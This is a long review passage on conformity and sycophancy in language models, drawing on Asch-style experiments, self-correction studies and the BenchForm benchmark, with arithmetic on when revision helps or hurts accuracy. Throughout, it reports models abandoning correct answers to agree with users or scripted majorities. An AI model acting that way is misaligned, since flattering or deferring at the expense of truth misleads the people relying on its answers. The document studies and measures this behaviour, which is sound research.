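# Conformity in language model answers and the effect of self-revision

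## What conformity and self-revision are, and how each is counted

A large language model often gives a different answer to a question when the prompt includes answers from other people or models. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model to name the oldest college in Cambridge, and it correctly answered Peterhouse. When they put the same question in a dialogue where several invented participants had already answered King's College, the model answered King's College too. A *scripted majority* is a set of answers like these, which an experimenter writes and shows to the model as if others had given them.

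Such switches matter because users are sometimes wrong, and because developers now build systems in which several models read one another's answers before settling on one. An obvious remedy is to tell the model to reconsider its answer. Whether that helps depends on how reconsidering changes both right and wrong answers.

*Conformity* is changing an answer towards the one others have stated, whether or not theirs is correct. A model conforms if it switches from Peterhouse to King's College because the others named King's College, and also if it switches the other way because they named Peterhouse. *Sycophancy* is conformity to the user the model is talking to, though definitions vary. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who call a response sycophantic if it matches the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes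 Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error and includes any affirmation of the user that replaces independent judgement.

*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) treats conformity to a group as sycophancy on a larger scale. Across 15 models, those that yielded more often to a single authoritative user also yielded more often to three agreeing agents. This correlation alone does not establish a common mechanism, since a model that handles the material poorly would probably yield to both. Zhang and Chen also report that the two kinds of pressure shift the internal activations of three open models in similar directions.

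In *self-revision*, a model reconsiders its earlier answer, usually in response to a *reflection prompt*, an instruction to double-check. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model receives no outside information, such as a tool result, the correct answer or another opinion. Despite the name, the revised answer can be worse than the first.

A model can revise its answer without input from anyone else. It can also conform without revising, as in the Cambridge exchange, where Zhu and colleagues used two separate prompts, so the model had no record of having written Peterhouse when it wrote King's College. A user who writes only "Are you sure?" creates a borderline case, hinting at disagreement without offering another answer.

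### Asch's experiments and the two kinds of influence

The vocabulary comes from social psychology. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine college men said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. Only one man in each group, seated near the end of the row, was a real subject. The others were instructed to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People judging such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the majority was wrong, 123 subjects accepted its answer in 36.8% of their judgements, although about a quarter never did.

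Errors increased with the size of the majority only up to three opponents. Participants erred in 3.6% of judgements against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. Having a single truthful partner reduced errors by three quarters.

Replications have produced different results. *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, describes a 2023 study with an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when subjects earned money for correct answers. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* describes a 1980 British replication in which a subject joined the wrong majority in one of 396 trials. The subjects were science and engineering students, who may have been unusually sure of their measurements.

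Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, and those who had yielded gave quite different reasons. Some had concluded that the group was right. Others did not want to spoil his results, or took their disagreement as a sign of a defect they had to hide. Deutsch and Gerard turned this difference into a distinction between two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). *Informational influence* is accepting what others say as evidence about reality. *Normative influence* is going along with what others expect in order to be accepted.

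Deutsch and Gerard reran the line task with 101 students and varied the social setting. Students who sat face to face with the false majority made an average of 7.08 errors over two series of judgements. Students behind partitions, who pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed choices as lights on a panel, averaged 5.92. Partitioned students who were told they belonged to a team competing for theatre tickets averaged 12.47, even though the tickets would go to the most accurate teams. Even the anonymous students outside a team made more errors than people judging alone, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to informational influence.

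They also tested the effect of commitment by having some of the partitioned students write down their own judgement before they saw anyone else's. Students who wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial made 3.90 errors, against 5.92 for those who wrote nothing. Writing on ordinary paper had a much larger effect. Students made 1.37 errors when they used unsigned sheets that they later threw away, and 1.38 when they signed the sheets and handed them in. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that even the students with unsigned sheets felt that others could see what they had written. They thought the erasable pad at least stopped students from misremembering their first judgement.

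Commitment improved accuracy in this experiment because the first judgement was nearly always right. If the first judgement on a hard question were wrong, the same commitment would make a correction less likely.

### What the human terms leave open

Researchers also use these terms for language models, to describe a pattern in the answers without assuming its cause. Deutsch and Gerard noted that a reading from a trusted measuring instrument can sway a person's judgement, even though the person isn't trying to please the instrument. A line in a prompt stating that five participants chose option B could influence a model in the same way. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether models conform for anything like human reasons or simply because they are uncertain.

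Uncertainty accounts for some conformity. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times to measure how much its answers varied, then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. On economics questions, seven models gave way an average of 10.1% of the time when their answers had never varied, and 37.6% of the time when they had. Guo and colleagues use the term "pure sycophancy" only for cases where a model gave way after answering consistently, and they attribute it to training from human feedback. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a model can repeat the same bad guess a hundred times without knowing the answer.

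*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for something like normative influence, using a question with no right answer. A model with a stated preference for, say, apples read that the colleagues it had consulted favoured bananas, then voted on which fruit the group should display. One sentence told the model whether the ballot was secret or named. Four of six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot, but switched much more often when a further sentence tied the vote to its performance review.

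The colleagues knew no more about fruit under a named ballot than under a secret one, so informational influence alone does not easily explain this result. But the result does not show that a model wants approval, because human writing often describes people voting with their colleagues when their names are on the ballot, and a model trained on that writing could reproduce the pattern without wanting anything. Bito and colleagues also found that the normative and informational prompts shifted activations in the earlier layers of one Llama model in different directions, though any difference in wording might well do that.

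Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They asked six frontier models to choose a word for a gap in a sentence, then added a scripted majority that preferred a different word. With ten supposed participants, models chose the majority's word 49 percentage points more often on average if they sometimes wrote it unprompted. The increase was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite but had never appeared in 100 tries, and zero if it gave the sentence a largely different meaning. They label the first case informational and the others closer to normative, but say they do so "not to claim that a model experiences social pressure".

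A single agreement score measures how much a model agrees but not why, as *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out about sycophancy. The practical question of whether revision improves answers is easier to answer, because it only requires counting how the answers changed.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Take a question with one correct answer and a model that answers it twice.

| First answer | Second answer | Effect on accuracy |
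| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right answer kept | None |
| Right | Wrong | One right answer lost |
| Wrong | Right | One right answer gained |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer kept | None |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | None |

In this table, conformity and a loss of accuracy do not always occur together. A model that switches from its own wrong answer to the group's wrong answer has conformed but is no less accurate. Accuracy can also fall without conformity, when a model switches from the right answer to a wrong answer the group did not give.

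Studies differ in whether they count a move to a third answer, neither the model's first answer nor the group's, as conformity. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, count every right answer that turns wrong under misleading pressure, whatever the new answer is. When the group is right, they instead measure the share of wrong answers that become right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, count only moves to the group's answer as conformity and list third answers and abstentions separately. Third answers and abstentions made up 2% to 9% of the questions their models had first answered correctly.

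Models would also change some answers when asked again, whatever the others had said. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by comparing unanimous dialogues with dialogues in which the participants gave scattered answers. The accuracy of a small Llama model dropped substantially only in the unanimous ones. For live discussions, the equivalent check is a *no-peer control*, in which a model answers again without seeing any other model's response.

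Two rates measure the changes that affect accuracy. The *harmful change rate*, *k*, is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the *correction rate*, *c*, is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. Because the rates have different denominators, their difference is meaningless without the initial accuracy, *a*.

Of all the questions, a share *a* began right. Revision spoils a fraction *k* of these, which costs *ak*. The remaining share, 1 − *a*, began wrong, and revision repairs a fraction *c* of these, which adds (1 − *a*)*c*. So:

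net change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The gain and loss cancel when *c* = *a*(*c* + *k*), so the break-even accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *k*). Revision helps when accuracy is below that level and hurts when it is above. Lee (2026) states the same rule in *Room to Reconsider* for models that a user has challenged.

Suppose that *c* is 40% and *k* is 10%, both invented figures. Out of 1,000 questions:

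| Initial accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 120 of 300 | 70 of 700 | +5 points |
| 80% | 80 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | −5 points |

This model is four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one. When 90% of its first answers are right, revision still lowers its accuracy, because it starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. In general, revision raises accuracy when the ratio *c*/*k* is larger than *a*/(1 − *a*), the odds that the first answer was right.

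Random switching is a useful baseline. On questions with four options, a model that switches at random is always wrong after switching from a right answer, and is right a third of the time after switching from a wrong one. Its *c* is therefore a third of its *k*, and its break-even accuracy is 25%, the same as guessing. To help a model that scores above 25%, revision has to be selective about which answers it changes.

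The rule is only arithmetic, so it holds exactly for the questions on which someone has measured all three numbers. It doesn't justify assuming that *c* and *k* will be the same on a harder test. Zhu and colleagues found that the small Llama model conformed more in the subjects it knew less well, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects.

A fall in conformity does not by itself show that answers have improved. A model that never changed its answer would show no conformity, but it would also correct no mistakes. Suppose that an instruction to stand firm halves both rates in the example, to a *c* of 20% and a *k* of 5%. The model now abandons half as many right answers but also corrects half as many wrong ones. The break-even accuracy is still 80%, and a model that starts at 70% gains 2.5 points from revision instead of 5.

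Some tests cannot detect this drawback. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues showed the model a wrong majority only on those it had first answered correctly, so there were no wrong answers to correct and *c* never appears. Hussain and Nielbo tested each remedy against both correct and wrong groups. They scored the right answers that a model keeps as *Resistance* and the wrong answers that it replaces as *Receptivity*, and they do not accept lower conformity as evidence of improvement without the Receptivity score.

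## Self-critique tests with no other opinion present

When a model revises its answer alone, it has no other opinion to conform to, so any right answers it loses are due to revision itself. Researchers who study group pressure have to account for this effect before they attribute lost right answers to the group.

In the usual test, researchers prompt a model to answer a question, then to criticise its answer, and then to answer again in light of the criticism. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this procedure in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% with its first answers, 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell further on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, dropping from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single round.

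These models are now several generations old, but the transcripts show how such losses happen. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When the next prompt told it to "find problems with your answer", it reported a problem that didn't exist, halved the total and answered $37.50. Asked what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword would cause, it first correctly chose "puncture wound". On review it switched to "competition", on the grounds that fencers normally use blunted swords.

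A prompt like that presupposes a mistake. Huang and colleagues also tried a more neutral prompt, which asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct. With this prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. But Llama-2, an open model from Meta, still fell from 64.0% to 24.0% on CommonSenseQA after one round, so the loaded wording cannot fully explain the drops in accuracy.

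### Where the earlier gains came from

Earlier researchers had reported that revision helped on these same tests. Huang and colleagues found that those researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only when its answer was wrong.

Under that rule, a right answer never goes through revision, so the harmful change rate is zero and accuracy cannot fall. When Huang and colleagues applied the rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would produce most of that gain. The questions have five options, so a program that picked at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would fix half of the wrong answers in two attempts and reach 87.9%.

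Some other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the model had to use all of the 20 to 30 words it was given, but this requirement was unclear in the original instructions. It was clear in the critique prompt, which included a question about which words were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran the task, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement clearly at the start, the model used 81.8% of the words before any revision, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

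Revision should also be compared with a majority vote that uses the same number of model calls. One round of critique and revision takes three calls, which could instead produce three separate answers to vote on, a method known as self-consistency. If revision is compared with a single answer, any gain might come from the extra computing rather than the revision itself. On GSM8K, a vote of three raised GPT-3.5's score from 76.7% to 82.5%, and a vote of nine raised it to 88.2%. With three calls used for revision, a slightly later version of the same model scored 75.1%, just below the 75.9% it scored with one answer.

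### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A model that criticises its own answer has to find a mistake and then correct it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 worked solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in most solutions, and a program marked the rest. The annotators had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly identified the first wrong step, or said there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

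When the models checked each step separately instead of the whole solution at once, they more often reported mistakes in sound solutions. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra check gives the model another chance to see a mistake that isn't there.

For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the marked location of the wrong step, and the model replaced that step and continued from there. On the object-tracking task, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when the restart point was random. Some solutions had reached the right answer despite a faulty step, and restarting those made three of PaLM 2's 45 right answers wrong, or 6.7%. They calculate that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%, as the break-even rule implies.

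PaLM 2 could therefore correct many mistakes when given their location. In real use, nobody marks the location, and a model that cannot distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones will change both.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Newer models do much better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model on tasks chosen to differ in how easily a model can check its answer.

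Answers to Boolean satisfiability puzzles are among the easiest to check. The model gets a list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and has to set every variable so that they all hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but the model can check one by going down the list. Stav and colleagues also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, in both open-answer and multiple-choice form. The remaining tests were multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require expert knowledge, and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

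For satisfiability, the second prompt told the model to act as a strict verifier, check each condition, and confirm or correct the solution. For BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, the model first wrote a critique, then gave a new answer in response to a third prompt. The BBEH critique prompt told it not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to report only specific mistakes. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Stav and colleagues give.

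| Model | Satisfiability: accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | BBEH multiple choice: accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 76 | 5 | 27.8% → 26.5% | 34 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 42 | 0 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 51 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 34 | 1 | 39.0% → 42.8% | 28 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 53 | 1 | 42.0% → 47.8% | 62 | 39 |
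| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 7 | 0 | 84.0% → 85.1% | 15 | 11 |

On satisfiability, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers and kept all of its right ones. On multiple-choice BBEH, it corrected 51 wrong answers but changed 53 right answers to wrong ones, 38% of those it had originally got right. On the open-answer part of BBEH, all five models improved, by 1.4 to 11.7 points.

On Humanity's Last Exam, all five models scored higher after revision, and the gain was statistically significant for two of them. But these gains overstate how well revision worked. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with only 22 right answers out of 200 and abandoned 17 of them, and its score rose because it also gained 22 new ones.

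The word games often have no single right move, so the second pass works more like a second opinion. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.088 to 0.275 out of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, which suggests it wasn't really choosing between the two clues.

The gap between satisfiability and BBEH does not by itself prove that easy checking caused it, because the prompts differed too. The satisfiability prompt spelled out a checking procedure that the first prompt lacked, so a better first prompt might have produced part of the gain, as in the writing task that Huang and colleagues reran. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with a vote that used the same amount of compute.

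Their analysis within BBEH is more convincing because the prompts varied much less. They had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, score each of BBEH's 23 tasks for how easy its answers are to verify. The average gain from revision tended to rise with that score, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Tasks that need more reasoning also tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.54. The object-counting task, which scored 70 out of 100 for verifiability, gained 10.1 points, while the film recommendation task, which scored 8, lost 4.3.

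The pattern is loose. The task with the highest verifiability score, completing sequences of brackets, gained 3.1 points, while logic-grid puzzles, with a verifiability score of only 36, gained 16.2. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had few errors left to correct.

Even when answers are easy to check, self-critique doesn't help if the model checks them badly. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and one line of arithmetic is enough to check the result. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 play the game and then revise its answers with Self-Refine, a widely used critique-and-revise method. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. When the model instead described the task and its constraints in general terms before trying again, its accuracy was 85.7%. This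 second method raised the accuracy of the smaller GPT-4o mini from 38.8% to 87.8%.

### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

Wan and colleagues report that o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 fell from 86.7% to zero with a method that has the model write a checklist and revise its answer against it. It is hard to believe that the model's reasoning failed this badly. More likely, the revised answers were in a form that the scoring program did not accept.

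Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) investigated this kind of problem in *The Calibration Floor*. If a model's first response runs out of space before it states a final answer, the scoring program marks it wrong. If the second response then states the right answer, the model seems to have corrected a mistake, even if it had reached that answer both times. If the first response states the right answer and the second runs out of space, the model seems to have lost a right answer.

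Chen and colleagues tested 29 combinations of model and task, mostly with small models, and measured the change in accuracy separately for questions where both the first and revised answers were readable. Where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, readability generally had a larger effect than real changes of answer. To test this further, they forced readable final answers from reasoning the models had already written. Across 14 combinations, this removed a median of 71% of the difference between the apparent effect of revision and its effect on readable answers.

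They also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. Revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but among questions where both the first and revised answers were readable, the net change was zero in all five tests. Each test had at most 200 questions and a large number of unreadable answers, so this is weak evidence about large models in general. It is still a good reason to check how many first answers were unreadable before accepting a large gain. Stav and colleagues do not report that number for satisfiability.

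### Whether stronger models correct fewer of their errors

Li (2026) argues in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own mistakes. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked each to correct the ones it had got wrong. DeepSeek, which had solved 94% of the problems, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (26.8%), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29.1%).

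The claim is based on very few problems. If DeepSeek had corrected three more, its rate would have been 26.7%, almost the same as GPT-3.5's. Li's confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other rates.

Li's explanation is that strong models make "deeper" errors, misunderstanding a problem rather than slipping in the arithmetic. This is plausible, since the problems a strong model fails are presumably the hard ones. But the models classified their own errors, and the classifications don't fit the theory very well. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest correction rate even though 63% of its errors were supposedly deep.

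The results from Stav and colleagues are also inconsistent on whether strong models correct fewer of their errors, which seems to depend on the task. On satisfiability, the share of errors corrected rose from about 50% for Mistral Large, the weakest model, to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest, though Gemini had only seven errors to correct. On the open-answer part of BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro corrected the smallest share, about 9%.

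Li also found little relation between recognising an error and correcting it. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong solutions wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet their correction rates were similar. However, Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% on recognition. The test could not measure how many right answers such a model would have changed to wrong ones.

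An accurate model may gain nothing from revising its answers, even if it corrects a good share of its mistakes. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their answers on up to three tests. On yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and lost only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because 89% of its first answers were right, leaving few to correct. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B lost 19.1% of its right answers but gained 25.5 points overall, from a starting score of 17.4%. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of that gain may be the kind of format repair that Chen and colleagues describe.

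Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang could check the underlying records for only two of these 82 results.

### Changes of course during reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and sometimes write "Wait" partway through and try another approach. Developers have presented these shifts as signs of self-correction. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether the shifts help. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and used GPT-4o to label changes of strategy in more than a million pieces of reasoning.

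Only 6.3% of attempts contained a change of course. In maths, the smallest model was right 14.4% of the time when it changed course and 32.7% of the time when it didn't. Part of this gap exists because models change course more often on some problems than on others. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing course does harm, since a model may well change course because the attempt is already going badly.

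Prompting the model to reconsider after it had finished gave a different result. The prompt was "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On a standard set of 500 maths problems, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

This gain is real, but it depends a lot on the model's low starting accuracy. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. It improved because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, any model that started above about 51% accuracy would have got worse. On cryptic crosswords, corrections only slightly outnumbered losses, by 5,380 to 5,004.

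*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning models reflect more on easy maths problems than on hard ones, so models may not reconsider their answers where doing so would be most useful.

### Training models to revise

A model prompted to revise its answer may never have been rewarded for doing so in training, so several groups have trained models to revise. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that reinforcement learning with outcome feedback makes self-correction usable, but training a model to imitate written examples does not.

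*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes one way to train self-correction directly. Each training example has correct steps followed by a wrong one. The training makes the model more likely to continue with a step that fixes the mistake, relative to the further wrong step it would otherwise have written. This addresses the correction rate, but because every such example contains a mistake, this part of the training gives the model no practice in leaving correct work alone.

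It can be hard to tell whether trained models have become better at revising or just better at the task. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a model that learns to write code that reproduces a chart and then to improve its first attempt. The first attempts also got better during training. To attribute a higher final score to revision, one would need to know how many first attempts revision improved and how many it made worse.

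Recent results for self-critique without special training are modest. *BiVerify* (2026) reports that Self-Refine left Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's average on five sets of competition maths problems unchanged at 36.5%. Combining backward and forward verification raised it to 41.2%, about eight more problems out of 170. In the same model's thinking mode, plain Self-Refine raised the average from 37.6% to 41.2%.

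The strongest mathematical systems repeatedly check and revise their work. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a 2025 pipeline that reached gold-medal level by having publicly available models verify and refine their proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 goes further by training one model to write proofs, another to verify them and a third to check the verifier. These results make the title of the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues look dated, at least for mathematics. It is less clear how much revision contributed to them. Another system, Nomos, achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition by generating many attempts, scoring them and combining the best, without using feedback to refine any.

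Papers on purely intrinsic self-correction have become rare, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). Almost all the new systems it covers base their critiques on an outside signal, such as the result of running a program. Relying on such signals may be good engineering, but the shift leaves little evidence on what the newest models do when a user simply asks them to think again.

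### Pressure from the prompt and pressure from other people

The wording of a reflection prompt can make a model more likely to change its answer, even with no other opinion present. Zhang tested this with 11 models and the yes-or-no questions, holding the first answers fixed and varying only the instruction. Under the mildest prompts, the model was told to keep its answer unless the passage contradicted it. Under the strongest, it was urged to switch if its reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. As the encouragement to switch grew stronger, the number of correct answers lost rose by more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

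Asking a model to find problems in its answer could be seen as mild social pressure. People rarely ask someone to find problems in work they believe is sound, so a model trained on human writing could take the request as a hint that its answer is wrong. It could also be following an instruction to switch. Self-critique tests can't distinguish between these explanations because they never vary who is asking or what that person seems to believe.

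These tests also don't show how well a model would hold out against a rival answer. A model that abandons a right answer on its own might switch to any of the wrong ones, whereas a group presents one particular answer, along with apparent evidence that others believe it. A model that rarely changes its answer alone could still give in to a group. Conversely, a model that checks a satisfiability puzzle condition by condition might reject a group's wrong solution as easily as its own, but Stav and colleagues did not test this.

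The tests show how much switching to expect when there is no group. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched away from 38% of its correct answers on multiple-choice BBEH after only being asked to criticise and revise them. If a researcher had first shown it a wrong majority and then asked it to reflect, a similar loss could easily have been mistaken for conformity, and the researcher would have needed a no-peer control to tell the difference.

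## First tests of reflection against a unanimous group

In January 2025, Weng and colleagues published BenchForm, a benchmark in which a model answers questions after six scripted peers have agreed on an answer. They used it to test a reflection prompt. With the prompt, Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave up about half as many right answers in the two main tests as it did without it. Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, gave up more right answers with the prompt in one of those tests.

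### How BenchForm gives the group a record

BenchForm has 3,299 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, the easier predecessor of BBEH. Some questions have a definite answer, such as who holds which ball after a series of swaps. Others depend partly on taste, such as which film a viewer would like next.

The peers have names (Mary, John, George, Tom, Tony and Jack), and each states the same choice in one of 21 stock phrasings without giving a reason. The model answers last, and the prompt tells it to state its choice and nothing else. Each model gets every question under five protocols:

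- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: the six peers first give the right answer.
- Wrong Guidance: the six peers first give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the prompt begins with five earlier questions that the peers answered correctly. On the current question they are wrong.
- Doubt: the peers were wrong on the five earlier questions. On the current question they are right.

The prompt doesn't mark the earlier answers as right or wrong, so a model would have to work out the peers' record. But in the sample prompts, each earlier round ends with a correct answer attributed to the model. The model therefore appears to have agreed with the group in every round under Trust and disagreed in every round under Doubt. A model could more easily continue either pattern than judge the peers' reliability.

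Weng and colleagues' *conformity rate* compares a model's answers in a group with the answers it gives alone. It is the harmful change rate under Wrong Guidance, Trust and Doubt, and the correction rate under Correct Guidance. The name does not suit Doubt, because the group's current answer there is right, so a model that loses a right answer has moved away from the group.

The *independence rate* is the share of questions answered correctly alone that the model also answers correctly under both Trust and Doubt.

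Weng and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2023 and 2024. These are the results, in per cent, for the five on which they later tried reflection:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Wrong answers corrected, Correct Guidance | Right answers lost, Wrong Guidance | Right answers lost, Trust | Right answers lost, Doubt | Independence rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-70B | 65.6 | 35.9 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 | 28.6 |
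| Qwen2-72B | 69.1 | 56.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 57.6 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 67.9 | 57.6 | 21.0 | 32.8 | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 53.0 | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 74.1 | 29.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 56.1 |

All five models were more easily swayed by a group's wrong answer when the group had answered correctly in earlier rounds, though the effect was very small for Qwen2-72B. Llama3-70B lost three times as many right answers with these earlier rounds (the Trust condition) as without them (Wrong Guidance). Most of the increase came from adding a single earlier round, which raised the share of right answers it lost to 33.9%.

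In one task under Doubt, the model picks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the usual English order. Llama3-70B got 69.7% of these right alone, but only 1.7% when six peers with a bad record named the right sentence. It almost always chose the other sentence, as it would if it were continuing the pattern of disagreement. If it had only stopped relying on the peers, it would have scored about 70%.

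On balance, Llama3.1-70B moved away from the group, even without a record to react to. It scored 64.1% alone, 73.7% when the group was wrong and 45.4% when the group was right. Weng and colleagues' conclusion that every model they tested tends to conform is therefore too strong. They did not include Llama3.1-70B in the reflection test.

### What happened when the models reflected

In the reflection test, the model first answered under one of the protocols, then received another user message that began, "Please re-evaluate your previous answer based on your own knowledge." The message allowed the model to agree with the others only if their reasoning rested on sound evidence, and instructed it to "prioritize your independent judgment". Weng and colleagues chose this wording after trying two on Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B.

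The message continued the same conversation, so the model could still see the question, the six peers' answers, any earlier rounds and its own first answer. It also instructed the model to favour its own judgement, which made it far from a neutral request to double-check. The peers had given no reasoning, so a model that took the instruction literally would have had no grounds for agreeing with them. Any fall in conformity could come from the second look or from this instruction.

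Weng and colleagues give some results only in a bar chart, so for those the table shows just the direction of the change.

| Model | Right answers lost, Trust | Right answers lost, Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-70B | 44.4% → 22.8% | 69.9% → 35.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 30.5% → 45.0% | 30.0% → lower |
| GLM-4-Plus | 32.8% → 18.2% | 40.4% → 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% → 11.0% | 26.6% → 11.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 15.3% → higher | 43.2% → lower |

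Llama3-70B had answered about 2,160 questions correctly alone. Under Trust, it got about 960 of these wrong without reflection and about 490 wrong with it. The improvement under Doubt is just as large but harder to interpret, because the answer the model had given alone was also the group's current answer. The model might have gone back to its own judgement or given in to six peers who happened to be right.

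The 68.5% independence rate reported for Llama3-70B after reflection is inconsistent with the other reported figures. A question counts towards that rate only if the model stays right under Doubt, and the model went wrong under Doubt on 35.2% of the questions it had answered correctly, so the rate can be at most 64.8%. The improvement from 28.6% would still be large, but its exact size is uncertain.

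Under Trust, Qwen2-72B lost about 700 right answers without reflection and about 1,030 with it. Llama3.1-405B also lost more right answers with reflection, under both Trust and Wrong Guidance. So the prompt backfired under Trust for two of the five models, including the one that was most accurate when answering alone.

### Why Qwen2-72B got worse

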